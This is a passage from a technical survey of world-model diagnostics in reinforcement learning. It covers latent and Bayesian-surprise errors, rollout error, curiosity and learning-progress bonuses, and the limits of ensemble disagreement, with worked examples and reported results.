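Complete collapse is the extreme case. Min and colleagues measured a squared latent error of only about 2 × 10⁻⁶ after five model steps in LeWorldModel without its anti-collapse term. The collapsed models had success rates of 2%, 40%, 18% and 48% on the four tasks, compared with 92%, 88%, 55.6% and 74% for the healthy models. Most of these rates come from a single batch of 50 episodes, so the exact differences are uncertain. Raw latent error is a poor measure even without collapse, because it depends on the encoder's scale. Shrinking every latent state to a hundredth of its size cuts the squared error by a factor of 10,000 without changing the information in the states. Dividing the error by the variance of the latent states corrects for scale, but it doesn't reveal whether the encoder has dropped an individual feature.

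If the encoder keeps the ball and only the predictor loses it, the latent residual does contain the error, although its total size may not show it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, studied this in V-JEPA 2, a large joint-embedding video model. On rendered scenes, a probe could read the presence of a hidden ball perfectly from the encoder's output. After a box had been closed over the ball for about half a second, the same kind of probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs. On films of impossible events, the model's total prediction error followed the amount of motion and never the moment that people rated as surprising. Xie and Alanwar therefore compared each prediction with the encodings of two worlds that differed only in the ball. Let $d_1$ be the prediction's distance from the encoding with the ball, $d_0$ its distance from the encoding without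 the ball, and $d_{01}$ the distance between the two encodings. Their score is

$$e = \frac{d_0 - d_1}{d_{01}}.$$

A positive $e$ means that the prediction is closer to the world with the ball. For a moving ball in the largest test case described in detail, the average $e$ fell from +0.014 to −0.030 in about a quarter of a second, and the share of predictions closer to the world with the ball fell from 92% to zero. Such a small shift is easy to miss in a total that mostly measures motion, which is a good reason to save the whole residual vector.

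### The divergence in Dreamer-type models

In Dreamer-type models, the usual latent measure is the divergence between the state inferred with the new observation and the state predicted without it:

$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big] = \sum_i \sum_k q_{ik} \ln \frac{q_{ik}}{p_{ik}}.$$

This divergence is often called Bayesian surprise. The latent state consists of several categorical variables (typically 32 with 32 possible values each), and $q_{ik}$ and $p_{ik}$ are the probabilities of value $k$ for variable $i$. Suppose one variable encodes the ball's position, and the new image makes that position certain. The variable adds 0.69 nats to the divergence if the model had given the true value a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if the model had given it 0.01.

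In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), the one-nat floor in training applies to the sum over all variables. If the model predicts everything else well, this term therefore doesn't penalize it for being as uncertain about the ball as about a coin flip. The recorded value should be the divergence before the floor is applied.

The divergence can be low even when the model predicts poorly. If the inferred state contains no information about the ball, $q$ is the same wherever the ball is. If the new image has no influence on $q$, then $q$ equals $p$ and the divergence is zero for every input. Fog in front of the camera can have a similar effect, because an uninformative image does little to change the model's prediction.

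High divergence values are ambiguous too, because sensor noise can raise them. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues added noise to the sensor data of simulated vehicles and robots and found that surprise grew with the noise's intensity. The divergence is also a single number without sign or direction, so an engineer looking for low-rank structure needs the probabilities used to compute it.

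Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, proposed a test that also checks whether the model relies on the image. They replace the memory $h_t$ with an empty one, $h_0$, and raise an alarm when this inequality fails:

$$D_t \le \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, q(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big].$$

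The right-hand side measures how much the image helps when the model has no memory. If the image contributes nothing, the right-hand side is zero and the test flags any surprise. The test also misses a dropped ball, because the ball's position affects none of the distributions in the inequality.

### One step ahead or many

How much early errors matter later in a rollout depends on the dynamics. Suppose the model makes the same error $d$ at every step and the dynamics multiply any existing error by $\lambda$. The error after $k$ steps is then

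$$e_k = \lambda e_{k-1} + d, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

Suppose the model adds an error of $d = 0.01$ at each step, and the dynamics multiply the existing error by $\lambda$. After 20 steps, the error is 0.05 if $\lambda = 0.8$, 0.20 if $\lambda = 1$ and 0.57 if $\lambda = 1.1$. The model's mistake is the same in all three cases, so a large rollout error may be due more to the dynamics than to the model. Rollouts can still make a small, steady error easier to see. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 0.01 is hidden by the noise in a single step, but with $\lambda = 1$ it reaches twice the noise level by step 20. Averaging 400 one-step residuals with independent noise gives the same ratio of error to noise and preserves when each error occurred.

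One-step error can also make a model that only copies the last frame look accurate. If the 4-by-4 ball moves one pixel sideways per frame, copying gives a squared error of 8 after one step and 32 after four. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) addresses this by reporting the error at each lookahead separately, alongside the errors from two simple guesses, that the object stays put and that it keeps its velocity. Its main measure counts only transitions in which the object moved more than 5 millimetres.

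The SmallWorlds benchmark shows how much the results depend on the task. Li and colleagues gave each model 10 real steps and then let it predict the next 90 on its own. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted states on three of the tasks. The units differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Spinning top | Steady rotation | Atari Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
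| Recurrent state-space model | 341.6 | 0.084 | 1,094.9 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.023 | 545.7 |
| MoSim | 0.63 | 0.00000013 | 2,683.9 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.3 | 0.0012 | 332.8 |

MoSim, which learns how fast the state changes, was the most accurate model on both physical tasks and the least accurate on Pong, where changes are often abrupt. Only its error grew exponentially with rollout length. The other three models had flatter error curves, but this does not show that they were accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that these models gradually lose information about the starting state and fall back on general knowledge of the dynamics. On the spinning top, error fell late in the rollout, probably because the top had come to rest and was easy to predict. Error can also be misleadingly low when a rollout drifts back to familiar states.

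Probe error also grows at different rates for different features of the same scene. In MotionJEPA, the model that Karmann and colleagues designed to retain moving objects, the probe error for Pong's ball rose from 0.005 in encoded frames to 0.122 after a five-step rollout, while the error for the score rose from 0.004 to 0.005. Averaging the error over the whole latent state would hide this difference.

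To diagnose a world model, an engineer should feed the executed actions into the rollout, because otherwise part of the error can come from differences between the imagined and executed actions. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, instead ran DreamerV3 16 steps ahead and let its policy choose each action from the predicted state. They also averaged the error over all 16 steps, so a sudden event affects 16 successive readings and its exact time is hard to recover.

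### The policy that gathers the data

A world model can look accurate because the policy stays in situations the model has learned to predict. Lu and colleagues found that the five Pong agents' world models produced consistent-looking rollouts under the agents' own policies, but failed when an independently trained controller chose the actions. They judged these rollouts by eye because the controller was reacting to generated frames, so there was no matching real recording. To obtain residuals, an engineer has to run the second controller in the real environment and feed its actions to the model.

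Lu and colleagues also froze each finished world model and trained a new policy entirely inside it. In the real game, the average score fell from 18.7 to −21.0 for STORM and from 20.8 to −11.6 for Simulus, another agent. Each result comes from one training run, but for each of the four agents they tested more widely, the new policies scored lower in at least 22 of 26 Atari games. One explanation they offer is that a world model only has to be accurate near the current policy, because training keeps updating it with fresh data. When they tested this idea by freezing the model partway through training, DreamerV3 and one other agent performed worse, but Simulus did not.

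SmallWorlds uses episodes collected with random actions, so its data doesn't depend on a trained policy. However, random actions may never reach the situations that a competent planner does, so recordings from the planner and from an independent policy complement each other.

### An outside referee

A feature that the encoder drops does not appear directly in latent space, and a small feature is easy to overlook in pixels. To find either, an engineer needs a measurement that does not pass through the model's encoder, such as the true physical state in a simulator, or a reading from a joint or a separate sensor on a physical machine.

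An engineer can compare a referee with a joint-embedding model by fitting a decoder from the latent state to the measured quantity, such as the ball's position. If the encoder has left out the ball, the decoder can do little better than output the average position. Its error is then about as large as the normal spread of the ball's positions, even when the latent residual is zero. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* uses this method to express its errors in millimetres. The decoder adds some error of its own, so the engineer should first measure its error on encoded real observations and then on predicted states.

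Separate readings are also more informative than their average. In a simulated robot arm, Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint. The prediction error was most prominent in the elbow's rotational speed, while several readings elsewhere on the arm hardly changed. Some other faults showed clearly in individual variables but disappeared in the average error. When they struck a real quadcopter with a broomstick, the average error rose sharply and then returned to its earlier level. The error in vertical velocity, however, persisted throughout the flight, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. The average would not have identified this structured error in a single variable.

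The referee sensor has to work under the conditions in question. If a car's wheels lock on ice, its wheel-speed sensors read zero while the car is still sliding, so an accelerometer or satellite positioning is a better choice. Keeping the referee out of the model's inputs is also safer, because Levy and colleagues' theory predicts that adding sensors for an independent, highly predictable process can cause the latent state to lose features of the original observations.

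### A recording protocol

The following procedure keeps the information that later tests need.

1. Freeze the model and use runs that were not part of its training data. Record both the planner and an independent policy, and note which one chose the actions in each run.
2. At every step, save the raw observation, the executed action and each referee reading with its own timestamp. Timing matters because a delay can imitate a missing feature. If the speed reading lags by 0.05 seconds, full braking on a dry road gives an error of about +0.39 metres per second, and coasting gives almost none. Ice produces the same pattern.
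3. Save the encoded state, the one-step prediction and the signed residual in full. For a Dreamer-type model, also save the probabilities in $q$ and $p$ and the divergence before the floor. At ten steps per second, an hour of residuals with 192 numbers takes only about 28 megabytes at ordinary precision.
4. If the model has a decoder, save its reconstruction of each real frame along with its prediction. Compute the pixel error over the whole image and over each object known to matter.
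5. Start rollouts at regular intervals and feed them the executed actions. Save the errors after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps separately, together with those of the no-motion and constant-velocity guesses.
6. Fit decoders for the referee's variables on one set of runs, and measure their errors on another, for both encoded and predicted states.
7. Record normal operation in the same format as a baseline, and set aside complete runs for later tests. Splitting the data by individual steps would put nearly identical neighbouring frames on both sides.

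## Separating missing knowledge from random noise

The size of a prediction error does not show whether it comes from noise or missing knowledge, which is why Schmidhuber's curiosity-driven controller kept returning to random events. The best remedies from later research on exploration check whether the error falls with more training. This check filters out noise, but it also filters out blind spots, because the error also stays high where the model cannot learn.

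### Rewarding prediction error

Many tasks reward an agent so rarely that random behaviour never finds the reward. A prediction-error bonus gives the agent something to pursue in the meantime. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

$$r_t = \|f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ turns an observation into a list of features and $f$ is a learned predictor of the next features. The bonus is high in unfamiliar places and falls as the predictor learns them. With no other reward, agents using one choice of features scored higher than randomly acting agents in 75% of the Atari games.

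If a transition is random, however, even a perfect predictor makes errors, and the bonus never fades. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the far end. Agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without it never got there. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training. This failure is called the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues add that a weak model or missing observations can cause the same problem even when the world is not random.

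Noise can attract an agent even when the agent has nothing left to learn about it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or switch on a display that shows random symbols according to a known rule. They prove that an agent rewarded for improbable observations always chooses the display, however much weight it gives to later rewards.

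### A coin flip and an unlearned rule

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts a coin flip with a question that has a fixed but unknown answer. A person can be equally uncertain about both. Similarly, a model can be equally uncertain about the next observation in two different states of its world. In the first state, a fresh coin flip sets the next observation to 0 or 1. In the second, the next observation is always 1, but the model has no data from that state yet.

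Suppose that after $n$ visits to a state, $k$ of which gave a 1, the model predicts $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Before any visits, it therefore predicts 0.5 in both states. The table gives the average squared error on the next visit.

| Earlier visits | Coin flip | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.270 | 0.010 |
| 98 | 0.252 | 0.0001 |

On the first visit the errors are identical, so their size says nothing about their cause. With practice, the error on the fixed rule vanishes, while the error on the coin stays near 0.25. (It rises slightly at first because a few flips give a poor estimate of the odds.)

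### Random network distillation

An early remedy avoided predicting the world at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took a network $f$ with random weights and left it untrained. They then trained a second network, $\hat{f}$, to reproduce its output on the observations that the agent collected. The bonus is the remaining difference:

$$r_t = \|\hat{f}(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1})\|^2.$$

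Burda and colleagues explain that using $f$ as the prediction target removes error due to randomness, because $f$ always gives the same output for the same image, and error due to a model that lacks information or capacity, because $\hat{f}$ can in principle copy $f$. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the method averaged 8,152 points, against 400 for a bonus based on predicting the next observation. The agent with the next-observation bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near a doorway nobody could predict which room the next step would end in.

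For diagnosis, this bonus mainly tests coverage, because it measures how unfamiliar an observation is and $\hat{f}$ never predicts the effect of an action. The bonus can be close to zero on a familiar-looking road even when the world model is badly wrong about braking. It can also fail on a television that always shows new images, because each one can be unfamiliar.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's own remedy in 1991 was to reward improvement instead of error. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write a one-step version of this rule as

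$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{t+1}),$$

where $e_t(\theta)$ is the size of the error that model $\theta$ makes on the transition at time $t$, $\theta_t$ is the model before it trains on that transition and $\theta_{t+1}$ is the model afterwards. Both terms use the same observed outcome, which is a weakness. In the two-state example, any update brings the prediction closer to the outcome just seen, even if that outcome was a coin flip. After eight visits, one more update reduces the squared error on the latest outcome by an average of 0.047 for the coin and by only 0.0017 for the fixed rule. The agent would therefore prefer the coin. Measuring the change on a fresh outcome gives a better signal. The first update then lowers the expected error by 0.139 for the rule and raises it by 0.028 for the coin.

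Learning Progress Monitoring, the method of Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, makes a comparison of this second kind. It uses the logarithm of the mean squared error,

$$\varepsilon_t = \log\left(\frac{1}{d}\|o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t)\|^2\right),$$

where $f$ is the current world model and $d$ is the number of values in an observation. A second network, $g$, learns to predict what this quantity was, on average, before the model's last update. The reward is

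$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t.$$

If $g$ is accurate and the model updates after every visit, the reward on the second visit in the two-state example is 0.81 for the rule and averages 0.12 for the coin. On the third visit, the reward is 0.58 for the rule and averages 0.03 for the coin. The small rewards for the coin are a side effect of averaging logarithms.

Hou and colleagues tested Learning Progress Monitoring in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable positions. A rival method visited the most positions without noise, but Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when an idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340). A second test, with a simulated car in a valley, measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered. Adding a noisy action reduced coverage from 76.5% to 67.0% for Learning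 Progress Monitoring, and from 90.9% to 12.8% for a prediction-error bonus. Learning Progress Monitoring was much more robust to noise than the bonus, but it ranked only fifth of seven methods without noise.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang start from the total improvement over everything the agent has seen. Each update changes the model's error on old transitions as well as new ones. For a transition first recorded at time $t$, the changes over the rest of training add up to

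$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \big[e_t(\theta_k) - e_t(\theta_{k+1})\big] = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{T+1}),$$

because all the intermediate errors cancel. The useful quantity is therefore the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic $\varphi$, learns to estimate it from the errors measured just after each update. The reward is

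$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - \varphi(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action.

This would be the plain prediction-error bonus if the critic always returned zero, and the one-step progress rule if the critic returned the error after a single update. The critic instead pools information from many visits and similar states, so a single lucky outcome has less influence.

The test environment is a 30 by 30 grid of cells. In one half, each cell has its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, each cell shows a new random pattern on every visit. The best prediction for a random cell is mid-grey for every pixel, which leaves an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. The agent starts at the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. The table shows the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

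| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation on the pixel patterns | 6.84 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 |

By step 15,000, the agent rewarded for prediction error had almost stopped visiting the learnable half. The agent rewarded for one-step progress did worse than random moves, which is consistent with the coin calculation. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400, long before the world model had learned the learnable half. In the last 5,000 steps, the Curiosity-Critic agent spent 71% of its time on learnable cells, compared with 43% for random moves. However, the grid is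 deliberately simple, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on games or simulated robots. Random moves also do unusually well in an open grid, where nothing blocks the way to the learnable half.

### Models that learn in context

All these progress measures require retraining the world model repeatedly. A large sequence model can instead adapt through in-context learning, in which its weights stay fixed and its predictions improve as its input grows to include more of the current episode. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that the prediction errors of such a model are not, in general, enough to measure learning progress.

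Classic learning progress depends on how well a model predicts a transition after learning from it. An engineer can test this in a retrained model by presenting the old state and action again. But an in-context learner predicts only what comes next in the sequence, and once it has seen the transition, the environment has moved to another state.

The researchers also looked for a substitute, using information gain as their standard. Information gain is how much a new observation reveals about the unknown rules of the environment. They proved that for every reward that can be computed from a finite number of the learner's predicted probabilities, there is an environment in which the reward's average differs from the information gain, even if the learner's predictions are ideal.

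One of the rewards they analysed shows where the error comes from. It hides a single observation $s_t$ from the learner and measures how much worse the later predictions become. On average, this reward equals

$$I(s_t; \theta) + I(s_t; s_{t+1} \mid \theta) - I(s_t; \theta \mid \text{later observations}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $\theta$ now stands for the unknown rules, and every term also takes the earlier history as given. The first term is the information gain. The last one shrinks to zero as the episode grows longer, because later observations reveal the same rules. The middle term remains. A robot's current position helps predict its next position even if the rules are fully known, so hiding it makes predictions worse although it taught the learner nothing.

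The middle term disappears when each outcome depends only on the chosen action and the fixed rules, as in a series of separate experiments. An engineer can then also measure classic learning progress by checking the learner's prediction for the same action again. Elmoznino and colleagues tested three tasks of this kind, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. When they added noise, agents rewarded for surprise gathered less useful data than agents acting at random, while both progress rewards still worked. Driving a car does not fit this case, because the car's next speed depends on its current speed.

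### Why a blind spot looks like noise

A model's error has three parts: noise, error that the model can still reduce, and error that it can't reduce because it lacks an input or the capacity. Learning progress responds only to the second part. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that their critic's baseline also includes the third, and they call this an efficient use of a limited model. That is reasonable for exploration, since the agent gains nothing from practising what its model can't learn, but it hides the errors that an engineer diagnosing the model is looking for.

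In the earlier 10-dimensional example, the noise contributes 10 to the total squared error and the hidden factor contributes 5. A critic trained on squared error would learn to predict 15 and subtract all of it, although a third comes from the hidden factor, which an extra sensor could reveal. The agent would then seek out the region less, so the recordings would contain less and less evidence of the blind spot.

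Suppose some cells in the grid instead have two fixed patterns, and show one when the agent enters horizontally and the other when it enters vertically. The world model receives only the cell's position. If two random patterns differ in 100 of the 200 pixels and both kinds of entry are equally common, the best prediction is grey in those 100 pixels. The error then stays at $\sqrt{100} \times 0.5 = 5$ on every visit. Curiosity-Critic would treat these cells like the random ones, although one extra input, the direction of entry, would remove the error.

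Rewarding information gain directly does not solve the problem either. Viteri and colleagues prove that maximising total information gain leads to good exploration when the agent has a finite list of possible worlds and gives each a nonzero prior probability. If every world on the list has constant grip, variable grip has zero probability, and Bayesian updating can never raise it.

Limited computing power can also make structure look like noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines both structure and randomness relative to an observer with a fixed computing budget. If a television shows the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, the images follow an exact rule, but no practical model could learn that rule by watching them.

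### Breaking the tie

When the error is large and has stopped falling, the full residual vectors may still differ from noise. In a cell with two patterns, the prediction lies halfway between them, so the residual is always the same vector with a plus or minus sign. The sign depends on how the agent entered the cell. In a random cell, the residual points in a new direction on every visit. The critic receives only the length of the vector, so it cannot use this difference.

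Structure in the errors is only a clue that knowledge is missing, since noise can also be low-dimensional and the pseudorandom television would show no pattern. The repeated trials described earlier provide stronger evidence. If the agent enters a two-pattern cell horizontally twice, the two residuals are identical and have an inner product of $100 \times 0.25 = 25$. For a random cell, the inner product averages zero with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a single pair is nearly conclusive. Restarting the pseudorandom generator from the same internal state would also reproduce the same images.

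Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned repeated trials into a training method. They collect two independent outcomes for each input and train a model to predict the second, both with and without access to the first. If the model already has the right probabilities, seeing the first outcome doesn't help. For an outcome $y$, the measure of ignorance is

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big],$$

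where $p(y \mid y)$ is the predicted probability of $y$ after the model has seen one other outcome $y$ for the same input. For a fair coin, both probabilities of heads are 0.5, so $V$ is zero. Now suppose that there are two coins that the model can't tell apart, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The model again predicts 0.5 for the first flip. After one head it predicts 0.82 for a second flip of the same coin, so $V = 0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.16$. This is exactly the variance of the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, around the model's prediction.

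*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to continuous measurements. If the model is well calibrated, the predicted covariance between the two outcomes equals the variance of the true averages among inputs that the model cannot tell apart. The paper also proved that the second outcome must be real. If an engineer copies a single outcome into both places, the covariance also includes the noise and no longer separates it from missing knowledge.

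A model can also learn when a previous outcome is informative. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) trained a model on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer and others with an answer redrawn at random each time. Before seeing an answer, the model was about equally uncertain on both kinds. When an answer appeared in its prompt, it changed its prediction for the fixed questions but not for the redrawn ones. However, each question included a label for its kind, which a model predicting events on a road would not have.

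On a real machine, the hidden factor may change between runs, but this weakens the evidence from repetition only gradually. If the factor's values in two runs have a correlation of 0.6, the eigenvalue of 5 in the 10-dimensional example falls to 3.

An engineer can still use learning progress to narrow the search, by setting aside the errors that more practice will fix and running the repeated trials where the error stays high. If the residuals there agree from one trial to the next, independent noise can't fully explain them, whatever the critic's baseline.

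## Where ensembles agree and are wrong

Ensemble disagreement is more convenient than learning progress, which requires repeated retraining, or repeated trials, which require a second run from the same situation. A program can compute the disagreement before the machine acts. Engineers train several predictors of the same quantity, give them all the same state and action, and treat a wide spread in their predictions as a sign of ignorance. But the predictors can all make the same large error, and then the spread is narrow.

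### Exploration and cautious planning

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) rewarded an agent for the variance among several learned predictors of the next state. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, applied the idea to a Dreamer-type model and called the resulting agent Plan2Explore. They train five small networks alongside the world model. Each network takes the latent state $s$ and an action $a$ and predicts the encoder's features of the next image. The networks start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so their predictions differ where data are scarce and converge where data are plentiful. The reward is

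$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k - \bar{\mu}\big)^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average prediction and $K = 5$.

An agent can measure its prediction error only after it reaches a state, but it can compute $D$ for states in an imagined rollout. Plan2Explore therefore trains its exploration policy inside the world model, which lets the agent seek out situations that should be new to it. Sekar and colleagues tested it on 20 simulated control tasks, with only camera images as input. The agent explored without rewards, then received a reward function and learned the task inside its world model. It performed almost as well as a Dreamer agent that had received rewards throughout.

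Disagreement is also less affected by noise than prediction error is. Suppose each member of an ensemble estimates a fair coin's probability of heads from its own 100 flips. The squared error on the next flip stays near 0.25, but the variance among the members' estimates is only 0.25/100, or 0.0025. With enough data, every member predicts the average outcome, so the reward for disagreement disappears.

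Sekar and colleagues justify the reward as an approximation to information gain, with the ensemble members representing the possible worlds. The limitation described earlier therefore applies here too. If grip is constant in every world under consideration, the agent gains nothing by checking whether it varies.

Cautious planning uses the same quantity as a penalty. This is common when a policy has to be learned from existing recordings, with no chance to try things out. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, describes several such methods. One of them, MOPO, subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the predicted reward:

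$$\tilde{r} = \hat{r} - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the reward that the model predicts, $u$ is the uncertainty estimate and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Another, MOReL, treats a state as unknown if the members' predictions there are too far apart.

### What the spread leaves out

Take a single number that the members predict, such as the car's next speed. Let the outcome be $y = m + \varepsilon$, where $m$ is the average outcome in the actual situation, including any hidden factors, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Member $k$ predicts $f_k$, and $\bar{f}$ is the average over all the members that the training procedure could produce. The error of one member is then

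$$y - f_k = \varepsilon + (m - \bar{f}) + (\bar{f} - f_k).$$

Squaring this and averaging over the noise and the members gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - f_k)^2] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(m - \bar{f})^2}_{\text{squared shared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f_k - \bar{f})^2]}_{\text{variance among members}}.$$

The cross terms vanish because the noise is independent of the members and averages to zero, and $\bar{f} - f_k$ also averages to zero. Disagreement estimates only the last term. Adding members makes that estimate more precise but does not reveal the shared bias.

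A feature missing from every member's inputs contributes to the shared bias. With enough training, every member in the earlier 10-dimensional example predicts $g(x) + b\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid x]$, so they all miss the real average outcome by the same amount, $b\,\tilde{u}$. An effect that no member's architecture can express also contributes to the shared bias.

Suppose five ensemble members have trained only on dry roads and predict how much the car will slow during a tenth of a second of full braking. The table gives made-up predictions for three surfaces, in metres per second.

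| Surface | Predictions | Actual reduction | Error of the average | Standard deviation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.76, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79, 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.016 |
| Gravel that the camera shows | 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Invisible ice | 0.76, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.016 |

The ensemble members extrapolate differently on the gravel because it looks unfamiliar, and their spread gives a useful warning. The ice produces the same inputs as dry road, so the members make the same predictions as they would on dry road. A planner that subtracts the spread from its reward would avoid the gravel and drive onto the ice, and a safety filter that relies on disagreement would raise no alarm on the ice.

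Young demonstrated this failure in trained networks with a version of the hidden-coin example. The coin sets the chance of a positive label at the unobserved input to either 10% or 90%, so the best prediction without knowing how the coin landed is 50%. The remaining ignorance is 0.368 nats, however long the networks train. In ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end. It would have been 0.368 nats if half the members had predicted 10% and half 90%, but ordinary training moves every member towards 50%.

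Disagreement can also be too large. Young analysed linear models with more weights than data points, where the data determine only part of the solution. Training never changes the rest, which keeps its random starting value. Doubling the scale of the starting weights therefore quadruples the variance among members, although the data and the true uncertainty stay the same. Disagreement on gravel would similarly depend partly on how the engineer initialised the networks.

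### Rollouts that return to familiar states

In a long rollout, ensemble disagreement can fall even as the error grows. Berger and colleagues tested this in two versions of the recurrent state-space model on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They trained each model five times on each task and gave it an ensemble of five one-step predictors. For each trained model, they selected ten starting states with low disagreement and ten with high disagreement, and ran 50-step rollouts.

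To measure the physical error, they decoded body positions from the predicted latent states and carried out the same actions in the simulator. The error grew in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Ensemble disagreement stayed low in the familiar rollouts. In the unfamiliar ones it started high but soon fell to the same low level, so it did not reflect the growing error.

Berger and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model pulls rollouts back towards states that were common in training. Suppose a robot starts a distance of 1 from the familiar region. In reality this distance grows by 10% per step, but in the model it halves. After five steps, the real distance is 1.61 and the predicted distance is 0.03, so the error is 1.58. If disagreement between ensemble members is proportional to the predicted distance, it has fallen by 97%. The members correctly agree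 about what would happen next in the predicted state, but the robot is not in that state.

The models also systematically overestimated rewards in rollouts that were not corrected by real observations. Berger and colleagues found this by comparing the reward predicted at each step with the reward that the same actions earned in the simulator. Predictions were accurate when each step started from a corrected state. A likely reason for the overestimates is that the training data came largely from a policy that already performed well, so the familiar states were also rewarding ones. Since Dreamer trains its actor on uncorrected rollouts, the errors could reinforce behaviour that works only in the model.

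The growing error and falling disagreement are measured averages over many rollouts. The evidence for the pull is weaker. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues call the pull an observation rather than a definitive finding. They also plotted a rollout from a conventional ensemble that predicts a simulated cheetah's physical state directly. Starting from an unfamiliar state, the rollout became unstable and disagreement was high, so the failure may be specific to this kind of latent model.

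### Disagreement near and far from the training data

Vakalis tested whether ensemble disagreement rises with prediction error on the simulated cheetah task. The ensemble had five separately trained PreJEPA predictors that shared a frozen DINOv2 encoder. When actions came from the policy for the task, the rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). Under random actions it was 0.027, with an interval that included zero. A further experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the policy's usual behaviour.

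This is a serious problem for planning, because a planner tries action sequences that the recorded policy would never choose. The error measure also understates error. All five predictors use the same encoder, so a feature that DINOv2 drops is missing from both the predictions and the targets. Even the correlation of 0.678 is therefore not evidence about blind spots in the encoder.

Vakalis also found that the predicted outcomes of different actions were closer together than the real outcomes, and that they moved towards the training data. This resembles the drift in the recurrent models, but the predictions did not meet a stricter test for a pull towards the training data, and the cause is still unknown.

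An obvious remedy is to combine disagreement with a measure of how far a state lies from the training data. In the PreJEPA models, giving the two equal weight improved the ranking of errors slightly, by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula to two other model families without adjusting it:

| Model family | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
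| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The numbers are rank correlations with the error at the end of the rollout, over tests that mixed familiar and less familiar situations. The combined score was slightly worse than disagreement alone in both families, so an engineer should check any such correction on the model being used. The table also shows that disagreement can remain informative over such a mix, so the near-zero result for PreJEPA does not hold for every model.

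### The right order but the wrong size

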